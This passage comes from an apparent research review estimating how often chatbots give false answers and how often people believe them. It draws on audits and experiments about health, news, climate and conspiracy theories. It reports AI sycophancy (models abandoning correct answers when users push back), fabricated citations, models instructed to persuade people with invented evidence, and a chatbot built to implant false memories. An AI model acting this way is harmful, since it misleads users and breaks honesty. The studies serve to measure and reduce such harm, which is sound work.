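*Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (Tay, van der Linden and colleagues, 2026) replies that the influence runs both ways and that the total effect includes indirect effects. For instance, a false story might lower trust in doctors this year and so reduce vaccination several years later, when nobody remembers the story.

Neither side changed its mind in this exchange. Mercier had already said in 2024 that fighting misinformation was not useless, and Tay and colleagues had argued that year that misinformation could be both a symptom and a cause. The remaining disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest and concerns whether people with the same level of mistrust would behave differently if they had never seen the false claim.

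### Results that would count against each side

A platform could test this without showing anyone a falsehood, by removing false and misleading vaccine stories from the feeds of a random half of its users and then comparing the two groups' vaccination records. If about half the users would otherwise get vaccinated, a trial with 15,000 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.3 percentage points, the size of the effect on intentions in the Facebook study. Detecting a difference of half a point would take about 314,000 people, which is feasible for a large platform.

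Higher vaccination in the filtered group would count against the sceptics, who expect people to find the same claims, or other excuses, elsewhere. If the larger trial found no difference, that would count against the view that such stories have much direct effect on vaccination, but the trial could still miss harm to a small minority. If the stories changed the decisions of one in ten heavy readers, and heavy readers were 1% of users, the overall vaccination rate would change by only 0.1 percentage points. Researchers would need to recruit heavy readers separately to detect an effect that small.

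Budak and colleagues describe a trial that gives the sceptics some support. For three months, it replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with posts in reverse chronological order. The chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources, yet the users' political attitudes did not measurably change. However, political attitudes are probably among the hardest to shift, and the trial also changed much else in the feed.

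Both sides could explain away an unwelcome result. Sceptics can attribute almost any behaviour to earlier attitudes, and their critics can explain a null result by pointing to indirect effects that take years to appear. A fair test would need both to commit in advance to an outcome, a population and a period. Mercier and van der Linden were open to such a joint study, though van der Linden suggested starting with a topic they agree on. Lack of access to data may be the greater obstacle. *Misinformed about misinformation*, an article in a Harvard journal, reports that platforms are ceasing to share data with researchers, and that lawsuits against universities and researchers in the United States have led academic institutions to close.

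## How often chatbot answers are false

Published error rates for chatbots range from under 5% to about 50%. In February 2026, Stanford University researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about the day's news, and the most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, got 4.4% wrong (Stanford HAI, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, 2026). A year earlier, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots health questions and judged 49.6% of the answers problematic. Most of the gap comes from differences in which questions the researchers asked, what they counted as an error, and which model they tested on which date. Few published rates measure exactly P(false), the first factor in the formula.

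### Ordinary questions and difficult ones

Tiller and colleagues published their audit in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, they asked each chatbot ten questions on each of five subjects (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), for 250 answers in all. They chose these subjects because misinformation is common in them, and they worded the prompts to strain the models. The abstract, which appears in Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), calls this approach "adversarial-like". The headline of the publisher's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026), does not mention it. Such a test helps developers find weak points, but the 49.6% figure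 does not estimate how often people get bad answers to the questions they normally ask.

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots on questions closer to everyday use. The researchers collected 222 common searches, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" and "What should I do when my child can't poop?", and typed each one into the public versions of four chatbots. The set still leans towards risk, because they left out questions that only ask for knowledge, such as whether adults can catch hand, foot and mouth disease from a child. They did this because wrong advice is more dangerous than a wrong fact.

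Accuracy in the Stanford test depended heavily on how the questions were asked. Gemini 3 Flash's 4.4% error rate was for multiple-choice questions. When chatbots answered in their own words, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points, and a drop of that size would raise Gemini 3 Flash's error rate to about 20%. The researchers also rewrote four days of questions about American and Canadian news so that each contained one false detail, such as a quotation credited to the wrong person. Four leading models had answered 88–96% of ordinary questions correctly, but with the false details their scores ranged from 70% for Grok 4 down to 19% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but got only 55% of the final answers right, so it sometimes detected the false detail and still answered incorrectly.

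Accuracy also varies with language and subject. The Stanford team found average accuracy of 79% in Hindi, against 89–91% in the other five regional news services. The chatbots could read Hindi well enough, but their searches often missed the Hindi article and returned an English page on a similar topic. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), UNESCO and University College London found a similar gap when they tested up to 33 models on climate science in 13 languages, with 88.6% of answers correct in English and 78.3% in Swahili.

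In the same tests, the best models correctly answered 88–96% of textbook questions, but only 71–77% of questions about whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. On questions about whether two climate policies would achieve more together than separately, the models averaged 33.8%, about what guessing would produce. People making decisions often need this sort of reasoning, so an error rate based on textbook questions probably understates how often they get false answers.

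### What counts as an error

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits of chatbots' news answers with the BBC. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%, which is the figure to use for P(false). The 45% also includes answers with serious sourcing problems, which affected 31%, although a trade site reported it under the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The choice between the two measures matters especially for Gemini, which had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely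 because of poor sourcing (EBU, 2025).

A chatbot makes a false statement when it cites an article that does not exist. In one test of questions about rosacea, a skin condition, 18–50% of the references from ChatGPT-5.2 and 10–58% of those from DeepSeek-V3.2 were fabricated (*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*). A patient who never looks up the references could still get sound advice, so an audit that counts every fabricated reference would give a high rate of false statements, most of which could do her little harm.

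Medical audits often count omissions, which are not false statements as defined here. Draelos and colleagues had physicians call an answer "problematic" if it fell below what a board-certified specialist would write. Such an answer might be false, but it might instead lack a warning, omit questions about the patient's history or leave the key point to the end of a long text. By this standard, 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's were problematic. Tiller and colleagues instead judged whether an answer could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or to harm if followed without professional guidance. They also marked answers down for giving unscientific claims the same weight as scientific ones, according to Rediff's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Health Advice* (2026).

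Some audits count refusals as failures. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online and rates news sites, reported in August 2026 that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) explain that the gap arises mainly because the Chinese chatbots often decline to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Those refusals may be a good reason to criticise the chatbots, but they contain no false statements.

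The Stanford audit has the cleanest scoring of these, but its researchers marked an answer correct if it matched a BBC article, so the answers they marked wrong were not necessarily false. For example, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while an English-language industry site gave the commonly cited 10–12%. The researchers marked a chatbot wrong for answering 10%. In about a third of the 1,497 wrong answers, the chatbot had similarly used one source in place of another, and some of these answers may not contradict the best available evidence.

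### Which model, and when

Draelos and colleagues collected answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 between September and December 2024. Developers have since replaced all four models. Tiller and colleagues collected answers in February 2025, 14 months before newspapers reported them.

Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test of much newer models, reported in *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*. On 3 August 2026, they entered 11 common searches about a wrist injury into ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity. They found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of the 44 answers (18%), four from Copilot and four from Gemini. Eleven answers per chatbot are too few to show much about which one is best, but the results suggest that errors were still fairly common in the free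 products at the time.

The news audits show mixed results over time. A BBC study from February 2025 found significant issues in more than half of answers, according to DW. The broadcasters found such issues in 45% of answers later that year, a modest improvement. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results at a UN meeting in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

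NewsGuard, by contrast, found that the share of answers repeating a false news claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise to developers making the chatbots answer more prompts and giving them access to the web. Both changes also improved some answers. If we leave out the refusals, the rate rose by only about a third, from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. Whether users were worse off depends on where they had been going for answers when the chatbots refused.

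How often a chatbot gives false answers depends on which version is tested, as well as when. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about claims it was checking and recorded 39 major errors in five months. It did not say how many answers it had checked, so an error rate cannot be calculated. Google and OpenAI objected that the charity had reached the models through a channel for developers, and that ordinary users get something different. Google added that its consumer website debunked the same claims when the company retested them, but by then Full Fact had published articles that the chatbot could find.

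A chatbot can also answer the same question differently each time. In October 2023, researchers gave three chatbots 28 prompts about Russian disinformation, running each prompt four times on each chatbot. Between 27% and 44% of the answers differed at least partly from what experts had judged correct, and answers to the same prompt often contradicted each other on the facts (*Stochastic lies*). Those chatbots are long out of date, but current ones also generate text with some randomness. In most of the audits described here, auditors asked each chatbot each question once. That is enough to estimate how often a chatbot is right across many questions, but not to show that it reliably answers any particular question correctly.

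In these audits, researchers wrote the questions or took them from search data instead of sampling real conversations, and they almost always asked them without any preceding discussion. The resulting rates are therefore best read as the probability of an error on a certain type of question. Calculating a chatbot's overall error rate would require weighting the rate for each type by how often people ask that type of question.

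### Chatbots compared with search engines

A chatbot's net harm depends less on its error rate than on the difference between that rate and the error rate of the source people would otherwise use, which is often a search engine. Few audits test both sources, but NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) does.

NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by China, Russia and Iran since December 2025. One was a neutral question about whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv that Russia had actually shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines in July 2026.

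*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots completely failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the first page of search results failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%). The chatbots fully debunked the story only about three-quarters of the time, and almost a fifth of their answers were muddled. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point* and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could not confirm the numbers. Counting muddled answers as errors raises the chatbots' error rate from 7% to about 25%.

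This would seem to reverse the result, but the rule for search engines was also generous. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so one accurate link was enough to pass, even if the user would have clicked on a different one. NPR did not test what people would read or conclude, so the comparison shows only that accurate information was more often available from chatbots. Including Russia's Yandex may also have raised the overall failure rate for search engines, and all the results come from just 15 stories.

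AI summaries, the short machine-written answers that appear above search results, debunked most of the stories but failed to challenge them at a higher rate than the ordinary results did. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. This matters for the counterfactual because many people who use a search engine instead of a chatbot now read an AI-written answer anyway.

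A Google spokesperson told NPR that such questions are "rare" and unlike normal use. That is a fair objection to treating 7% or 25% as a general error rate, but a weaker one to comparing chatbots with search engines, since both faced the same questions. It is less clear whether the chatbots' advantage extends to medicine or money. They may have done well partly because fact-checkers had already covered the claims. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Nobody publishes a fact-check on whether a particular patient can safely take two medicines together, although drug databases may serve the same purpose.

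### Errors that depend on the user

Some errors appear only when the user pushes for them, because language models tend to agree with the user. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. In the study by UNESCO and University College London, presented in November 2026, researchers challenged correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. They first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, then offered invented evidence. All 15 models abandoned some correct answers, and some ended up denying that carbon dioxide is the main cause of global warming. Yet the same models had answered about 90% of neutral questions correctly, according to Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*.

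The best-known figure from this experiment is that about eight in ten of the answers *that changed* did so at the first objection. In an interview with UN News, the report's lead author at UNESCO made it sound as though models reverse themselves in eight out of ten cases when a user disagrees, but the figure leaves out answers that never changed. If, hypothetically, 20% of all challenged answers had changed, about 16% would have changed at the first objection.

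Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the UNESCO report names only two of the 15 models and gives no results by model for this experiment. He tested three chatbots himself in 27 conversations about three false climate claims. No chatbot changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini kept calling the claims false, but the free version of ChatGPT stopped doing so in five of nine conversations, four of them after he claimed to be a climate scientist. There were too few conversations to estimate a rate, but the results are a reason to doubt that all current chatbots give in as easily as the UNESCO average might suggest.

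Researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, in long conversations in which the user kept repeating false statements. All seven were more likely to accept falsehoods on obscure topics, as University of Arizona News reported in September 2026. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same claim. Four of the seven, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected every error when the researchers gave them a second attempt. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves its answer. A follow-up message can evidently make an answer more or less accurate, perhaps depending on whether the user asks for a check or insists on a view.

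A chatbot may give misleading claims to a user who hasn't argued for them. The campaign group Global Witness tested chatbots with invented users, some of whom had expressed doubts about vaccines and COVID-19 (*AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas*, 2025). Grok gave the doubters climate denial content, according to The Nerve. ChatGPT also shared misleading claims but added a warning when it recommended climate sceptics, while Meta AI made similar recommendations to doubters and other users (Radio Free's *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies denial and disinformation*, 2025).

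If sycophancy is common, chatbots give false statements disproportionately to people who already believe them. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people ask about a vaccine, and 100 of them already believe a false story about it. If the chatbot gives a false answer to 5% of the others and 40% of the believers, it produces 85 false answers, 40 of them to believers. An audit with neutral questions would miss most of those 40 and report a rate of 5% instead of 8.5%. But those 40 answers matter little for the "newly believed" factor, because the people who received them already held the belief.

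They still matter as missed chances to correct a false belief. Someone who argues with a correct answer has seen it, and might have been persuaded if the chatbot had not backed down. The invented example also rests on the assumption that people who push back already believe the false claim. Some are only unsure and want to see whether the chatbot will keep its answer when challenged. If it gives in, they could form a new false belief.

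### Trivial errors and dangerous ones

A total error rate gives a wrong figure for the number of Indian sailors the same weight as a wrong dose for a baby. The rate of dangerous errors is more useful for estimating harm, and several audits report something close to it.

| Audit | Questions | All errors counted | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiller and colleagues | Health topics, worded to strain the models | 49.6% problematic | 19.6% highly problematic |
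| Draelos and colleagues | Common patient searches | 21.6–43.2% problematic | 5–13% unsafe |
| Ying and colleagues | Common searches on a wrist injury | 18% inaccurate or misleading | None potentially harmful |
| EBU | Common news questions | 45% with a significant issue | 20% with major accuracy problems |
| NPR (chatbots) | Foreign propaganda | About 25% not fully debunked | 7% with no challenge at all |
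| Stanford HAI | Same-day news, multiple choice | 4.4% wrong (best model) | Not graded |

In each audit that graded errors by severity, less than half of the errors were serious. Only the three medical audits graded them by possible harm to the user. The broadcasters and NPR graded how badly an answer misinforms, and an answer can be completely wrong about a monastery in Kyiv without putting the reader at risk. The severity split for Tiller and colleagues comes from HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), which also reports that two experts rated the answers.

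The 5–13% from Draelos and colleagues is the most useful of these figures for everyday medical questions, but it has two weaknesses besides the age of the models. Only one physician judged each question, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed. The study also counted an answer as "unsafe" if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it, regardless of how likely or severe the harm would be.

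The physicians' rate of unsafe answers also includes some that contain no false statement. In one of the researchers' examples, a chatbot recommends salty broth during an illness, which is reasonable advice for most adults but could harm a one-week-old baby.

Ying and colleagues found no potentially harmful advice in their test, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that newer chatbots are safer. A chatbot has few opportunities to endanger anyone when answering questions about a wrist injury. Even if 5% of such answers were harmful, a sample of 44 would contain none about one time in ten. Repeating the 222 patient questions with current models, and having at least two physicians review each answer, would provide much better evidence.

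## How often people believe false chatbot answers

A false answer does no harm to a user who rejects it. Researchers say that people *rely* on a chatbot when they adopt its answer, and *over-rely* on it when that answer is wrong. Experiments on over-reliance supply the second factor in the formula, P(newly believed, given false). Their results range from 6% to 96%, partly because the chatbots did different things in different experiments.

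In some experiments, researchers tell the model to argue for a falsehood, and it keeps offering evidence and answering objections to persuade the user. In others, the chatbot gives a wrong answer without pressing it, either because it made a mistake or because the researchers chose one of its mistakes to display. Everyday errors are mostly of this second kind, such as ChatGPT's false claim that Paxlovid is safe to take with verapamil. A model told to persuade will probably mislead more people than an ordinary mistake would, but experiments with such models can still show what makes people accept or resist a falsehood.

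### An assistant that was always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on whether people notice that an assistant is unreliable. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. They got about 49% right, no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to invent facts. They told participants only that their "advisor" might not always be correct.

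To give the assistant a track record, the researchers had it argue for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers. After each conversation, some participants received feedback telling them the correct answer, and others did not.

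The third experiment, with 420 undergraduates, was the hardest test for the assistant. It argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Instead of a conversation, some participants got a one-line hint, "The correct answer is", followed by the wrong option. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

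| Assistant's earlier record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

All of these figures are for false answers. The 67% is how often people gave up a correct answer because a previously reliable assistant contradicted it, not the share of good advice that people followed.

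Without feedback, the assistant's bad record made no statistically significant difference (48% versus 38%). Participants resisted some of the false arguments in the earlier conversations, but they don't seem to have concluded that the assistant was unreliable. Outside the laboratory, people rarely get prompt and clear feedback, and some of the feedback they get is misleading. For example, a patient who takes two incompatible drugs after a chatbot says they are safe together, and happens to feel fine, may conclude that the chatbot was right.

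When participants received feedback, an assistant's good record made a later falsehood more believable. The first two factors in the formula are therefore not independent, and as chatbots make fewer mistakes, users may believe the remaining ones more readily. In the first experiment, in which 123 students received feedback, 96% of participants believed a false answer from an assistant that had always been right, compared with 71% for one that had been right half the time. An assistant that is wrong in half of its conversations and believed 71% of the time would mislead about 36 users per 100 conversations, while one that is wrong in a fifth and believed 96% of the time would mislead about 19. Greater reliability would still reduce the number of people misled, but by a smaller proportion than it reduced errors. This calculation is only an illustration, because both belief rates come from groups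 of fewer than 25 people.

#### Confidence and prior knowledge

In the first two experiments, the last question was one participants were unsure about. Without feedback, about 89% of them switched to the assistant's answer, whatever its record, and false arguments worked about as well as true ones. But many of these people were close to guessing and might have changed their answer if simply asked again. By the researchers' formula, about 38% would have switched by chance, compared with 3% of the confident participants in the third experiment. Subtracting these figures leaves an effect of about 50 percentage points for unsure people and 35 to 45 for confident ones, a much smaller gap than in the raw percentages. The chance figures are calculated from people's confidence ratings, and a control group that answered twice without any conversation would have given a better estimate.

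In all four experiments, people were harder to talk out of a right answer when they were more confident in it. The researchers' model predicts that the assistant would talk 82% of people out of a right answer they were 50% sure of, and 60% out of one they were 90% sure of. Encouragingly, confidence did much less to keep people from giving up wrong answers. Participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no better at resisting the assistant, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat better.

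Some falsehoods were also easier to defend than others. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the task is to find when it was half its final size. Anyone can work backwards to see that the answer is the day before the last. The model abandoned the false answer in 54% of those conversations. Users can rarely check answers about drug interactions this way, because they can't work them out by reasoning alone.

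#### Comparison with human advisers

The fourth experiment, run online with American adults, compared GPT-5 with human participants who had the same instructions to persuade. In the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of people when arguing for a falsehood, and the humans persuaded 33%. If people would otherwise have asked a friend, this suggests that they may accept a chatbot's mistake more readily than the friend's. But the human persuaders were strangers arguing for whichever side the researchers assigned, so the result is weak evidence about how a chatbot compares with a doctor or a trusted relative.

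Participants probably believed false answers more often in these experiments than they would believe a chatbot's ordinary mistakes, because the model's answers were meant to persuade and participants were neither rewarded for being right nor penalized for being wrong. The researchers also measured belief immediately. Jones and colleagues found changes in confidence of up to 48 points, and they note that comparable studies typically find changes of 5 to 15 points.

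The one-line hints are more like a chatbot's passing mistake than the conversations are, but they included no reasons, and chatbot answers usually do. For someone who is confident of the truth and gets no feedback, the effect of an ordinary wrong answer is therefore probably between the 16–19% for hints and the 38–48% for conversations.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested people's existing beliefs. Across four experiments, 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, rated its truth from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it.

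In the first experiment, the researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size was not significant, so arguing for the truth was not clearly more effective on average. However, belief fell by at least 40 points in 16% of people when the model argued against the theory, but rose by that much in only 7% when it argued for it. Many people became only slightly less doubtful, so the average rise of 13.6 points doesn't mean that one person in seven became a believer.

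The ordinary version of GPT-4o was almost as effective, raising belief by 11.9 points. When the researchers instructed it to use only accurate arguments, the increase fell to 4.6 points, while its ability to reduce belief hardly changed. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model did not really do so and often argued against it. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, although the share of its checkable claims that were false had dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%. It could mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out context, much as the *Chicago Tribune* headline did. An estimate that counts only false statements would miss most of the effect of such arguments.

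The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers' choices therefore strongly affect how far a model can be made to mislead people, though this matters more for deliberate misuse than for unintentional errors.

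After the first experiment, participants whom the model had misled learned of the deception and had a second AI conversation that rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. This shows that the new beliefs were not hard to correct, but users at home seldom get a point-by-point correction a few minutes after a wrong answer. The participants had also chosen theories they were unsure about, so the result may not hold for committed believers or for people who had never heard of the theory.

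### Wrong answers given in passing

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes experiments in which people solved reasoning puzzles with the option of consulting ChatGPT. Participants consulted it more than half the time, Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton. The 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (Orland, 2026). The researchers use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting AI answers in place of one's own reasoning.

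The 73% is probably too high for the "newly believed" factor. The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test (Wharton Executive Education, 2026), which is known for questions with a tempting wrong answer. If the chatbot gave that answer, many people would have given it without the chatbot. The chatbot may still have harmed them by making them surer of it. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that access to the chatbot raised people's confidence even when its advice was wrong. People who trusted technology more accepted more of the wrong answers, and people who enjoy deep thinking rejected more of them.

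A smaller experiment was closer to how people look things up. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with four options each, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot. The wrong answers were believable because the researchers chose the most common misleading answer from search results. On the plant question, the chatbot named Venezuela instead of Colombia.

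The coefficients in the researchers' statistical model imply that a typical participant accepted a wrong answer about 35% of the time from a neutral chatbot and about 53% of the time from one that used emojis and a friendly tone. Both figures are rough, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 55%. They also include people who would have chosen the same wrong answer without the chatbot. Someone guessing at random would have picked the wrong answer a quarter of the time, and someone searching the web might have found the same misleading pages.

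#### Physicians and citations

Experts also accept some of the mistakes that AI systems ordinarily make. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an answer from an AI system that looks up medical texts and cites them, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and could revise their own. The study tested errors that arose naturally, but the physicians examined the citations more deliberately than they might at work.

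The system raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they were right at first and the system was wrong.

The physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought no citation supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. The researchers did not randomly assign supporting citations, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of citations alone. Physicians already inclined to believe an answer may judge its sources more generously, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have concerned harder questions. With so few cases, the size of the gap is also uncertain.

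Citations may still reduce over-reliance on average. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on whether people notice AI errors and found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained visible inconsistencies. Explanations without sources increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. The finding about sources is compatible with the physicians' behaviour, because opening a source can show readers that it doesn't support the answer but can also mislead those who think it does.

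### Who checks the answer

Most experiments record only whether people end up with the wrong answer. Blanchard and colleagues recommend also measuring whether people doubted the answer and whether they checked it, since a person can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the error.

Yazan and colleagues tracked whether participants checked a chatbot's answers, using a browser extension that recorded which pages they visited. Most participants were consistent, with 82 of the 199 looking at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The researchers detected no difference in how often participants checked right and wrong answers. Those with more trust in chatbots checked less. The extension may have attracted unusually careful participants, and knowing that researchers were recording their visits may have encouraged people to check.

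Looking at more websites did not make participants more accurate. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they did no better on questions where they consulted more of them than usual. This suggests that the advantage came from differences between people rather than from the extra tools. Participants who knew more about how chatbots work were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, though they did not check more often. The paper also cites five experiments by Aslett and co-authors in which searching online made people more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

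*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether chatbots could encourage users to check their answers. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and received a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. A more conversational style made the answers seem more credible, even when they were absurd.

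The researchers also compared four designs: no option to check the answer, a small icon warning of possible errors, an optional button for checking, and a button that people had to click before they could continue. Nearly half of the participants checked when they had the choice. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check, and the icon alone did not reduce it. People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, so comparing them with everyone else could exaggerate the benefit of checking. Checking inside the chatbot is also easier than finding and reading a medical source, and other chatbots may not have this feature.

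The icon's failure fits with other research on general warnings. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Warnings about the particular tasks on which a system tends to fail look more promising, because a notice under every answer gives users no reason to check one answer more than another.

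### False memories

A chatbot can also change what people believe about their own experience. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), people watched a video of a robbery and then answered questions about it, some of which contained false details. False memories made up 36.4% of responses to the misleading questions when a generative chatbot asked them, 26.8% when a chatbot with a fixed script did, and 21.6% in a written survey. The generative chatbot produced nearly three times as many false memories as a control condition.

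The rate of false memories from the chatbot had not fallen a week later, when it was 36.8%. The rate for the survey had risen to 29.2% by then, so the gap between the two had shrunk by about half. This is useful evidence that a false belief from a chatbot can last, since most of the other experiments measured belief only within the session.

However, the chatbot in this experiment was designed to mislead participants, unlike one that makes an ordinary mistake. When a participant said they were unsure about a false detail, such as a robber's tattoo, the chatbot kept suggesting it. A chatbot that wrongly summarises a user's account of an argument or an illness might have a similar effect, but this experiment did not test that.

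### A range for the estimate

To make these results comparable, the table subtracts a rough estimate of how many people would have held the false belief without the chatbot's answer. All three rows from Jones and colleagues are for people who received no feedback.

| Experiment | Accepted the answer | Would have anyway | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, hint, confident people | 16–19% | 3% | 13–16 pp |
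| Jones and colleagues, argument, confident people | 38–48% | 3% | 35–45 pp |
| Jones and colleagues, argument, unsure people | 89% | 38% | about 50 pp |
| Chanda and colleagues, physicians who were right | 35% | probably few | up to 35 pp |
| Yazan and colleagues, web search available | 35–53% | 25%, if guessing | 10–28 pp |
| False memories of a robbery | 36% | about 12% | about 24 pp |

A defensible range for P(newly believed, given false) is 15–50%, with 30% as a middle value. The top of the range comes from models that were trying to persuade unsure people, and an ordinary mistake should seldom convince a larger share on a two-choice question. A bare wrong answer that contradicts something people feel sure of falls near the bottom, as does the lower estimate for people who could search the web. The middle value gives most weight to the studies of plain mistakes. The range is a judgement,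 not a statistical interval, because no study in the table observed people asking questions that mattered to them.

The range applies only to users who do not already hold the false belief. Many may already hold it, since about half of people's first answers to the two-choice questions were wrong. If half of the users who receive a false answer already agree with it, the middle value drops from 30% to 15%. For some open-ended questions, the figure could exceed 50%, because there are almost no users to subtract for already holding the false belief. For example, few people who ask for the right dose of a medicine would have arrived at the same wrong number on their own.

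The right value for a particular question depends on what the user knows and can check. It should be well below 15% for a pharmacist who asks whether Paxlovid is safe with verapamil, because she probably knows about the interaction and has a drug database at hand. It is likely to be near the top of the range for a patient with no medical training, who knows little that would make her doubt the answer and may get no feedback until she is ill. A citation that seems to support the answer would make it more convincing to her. The probability falls if she checks the leaflet in the box, finds the right warning and believes it over the chatbot.

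## How often people act on what a chatbot says

A chatbot can get people to act as well as change their minds, but the conversations that change minds most do not necessarily lead to the most action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both outcomes in 14,779 UK adults. In two experiments, models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to pig welfare. A control group talked to a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. The researchers counted participants as signing only if they opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails and completed the process.

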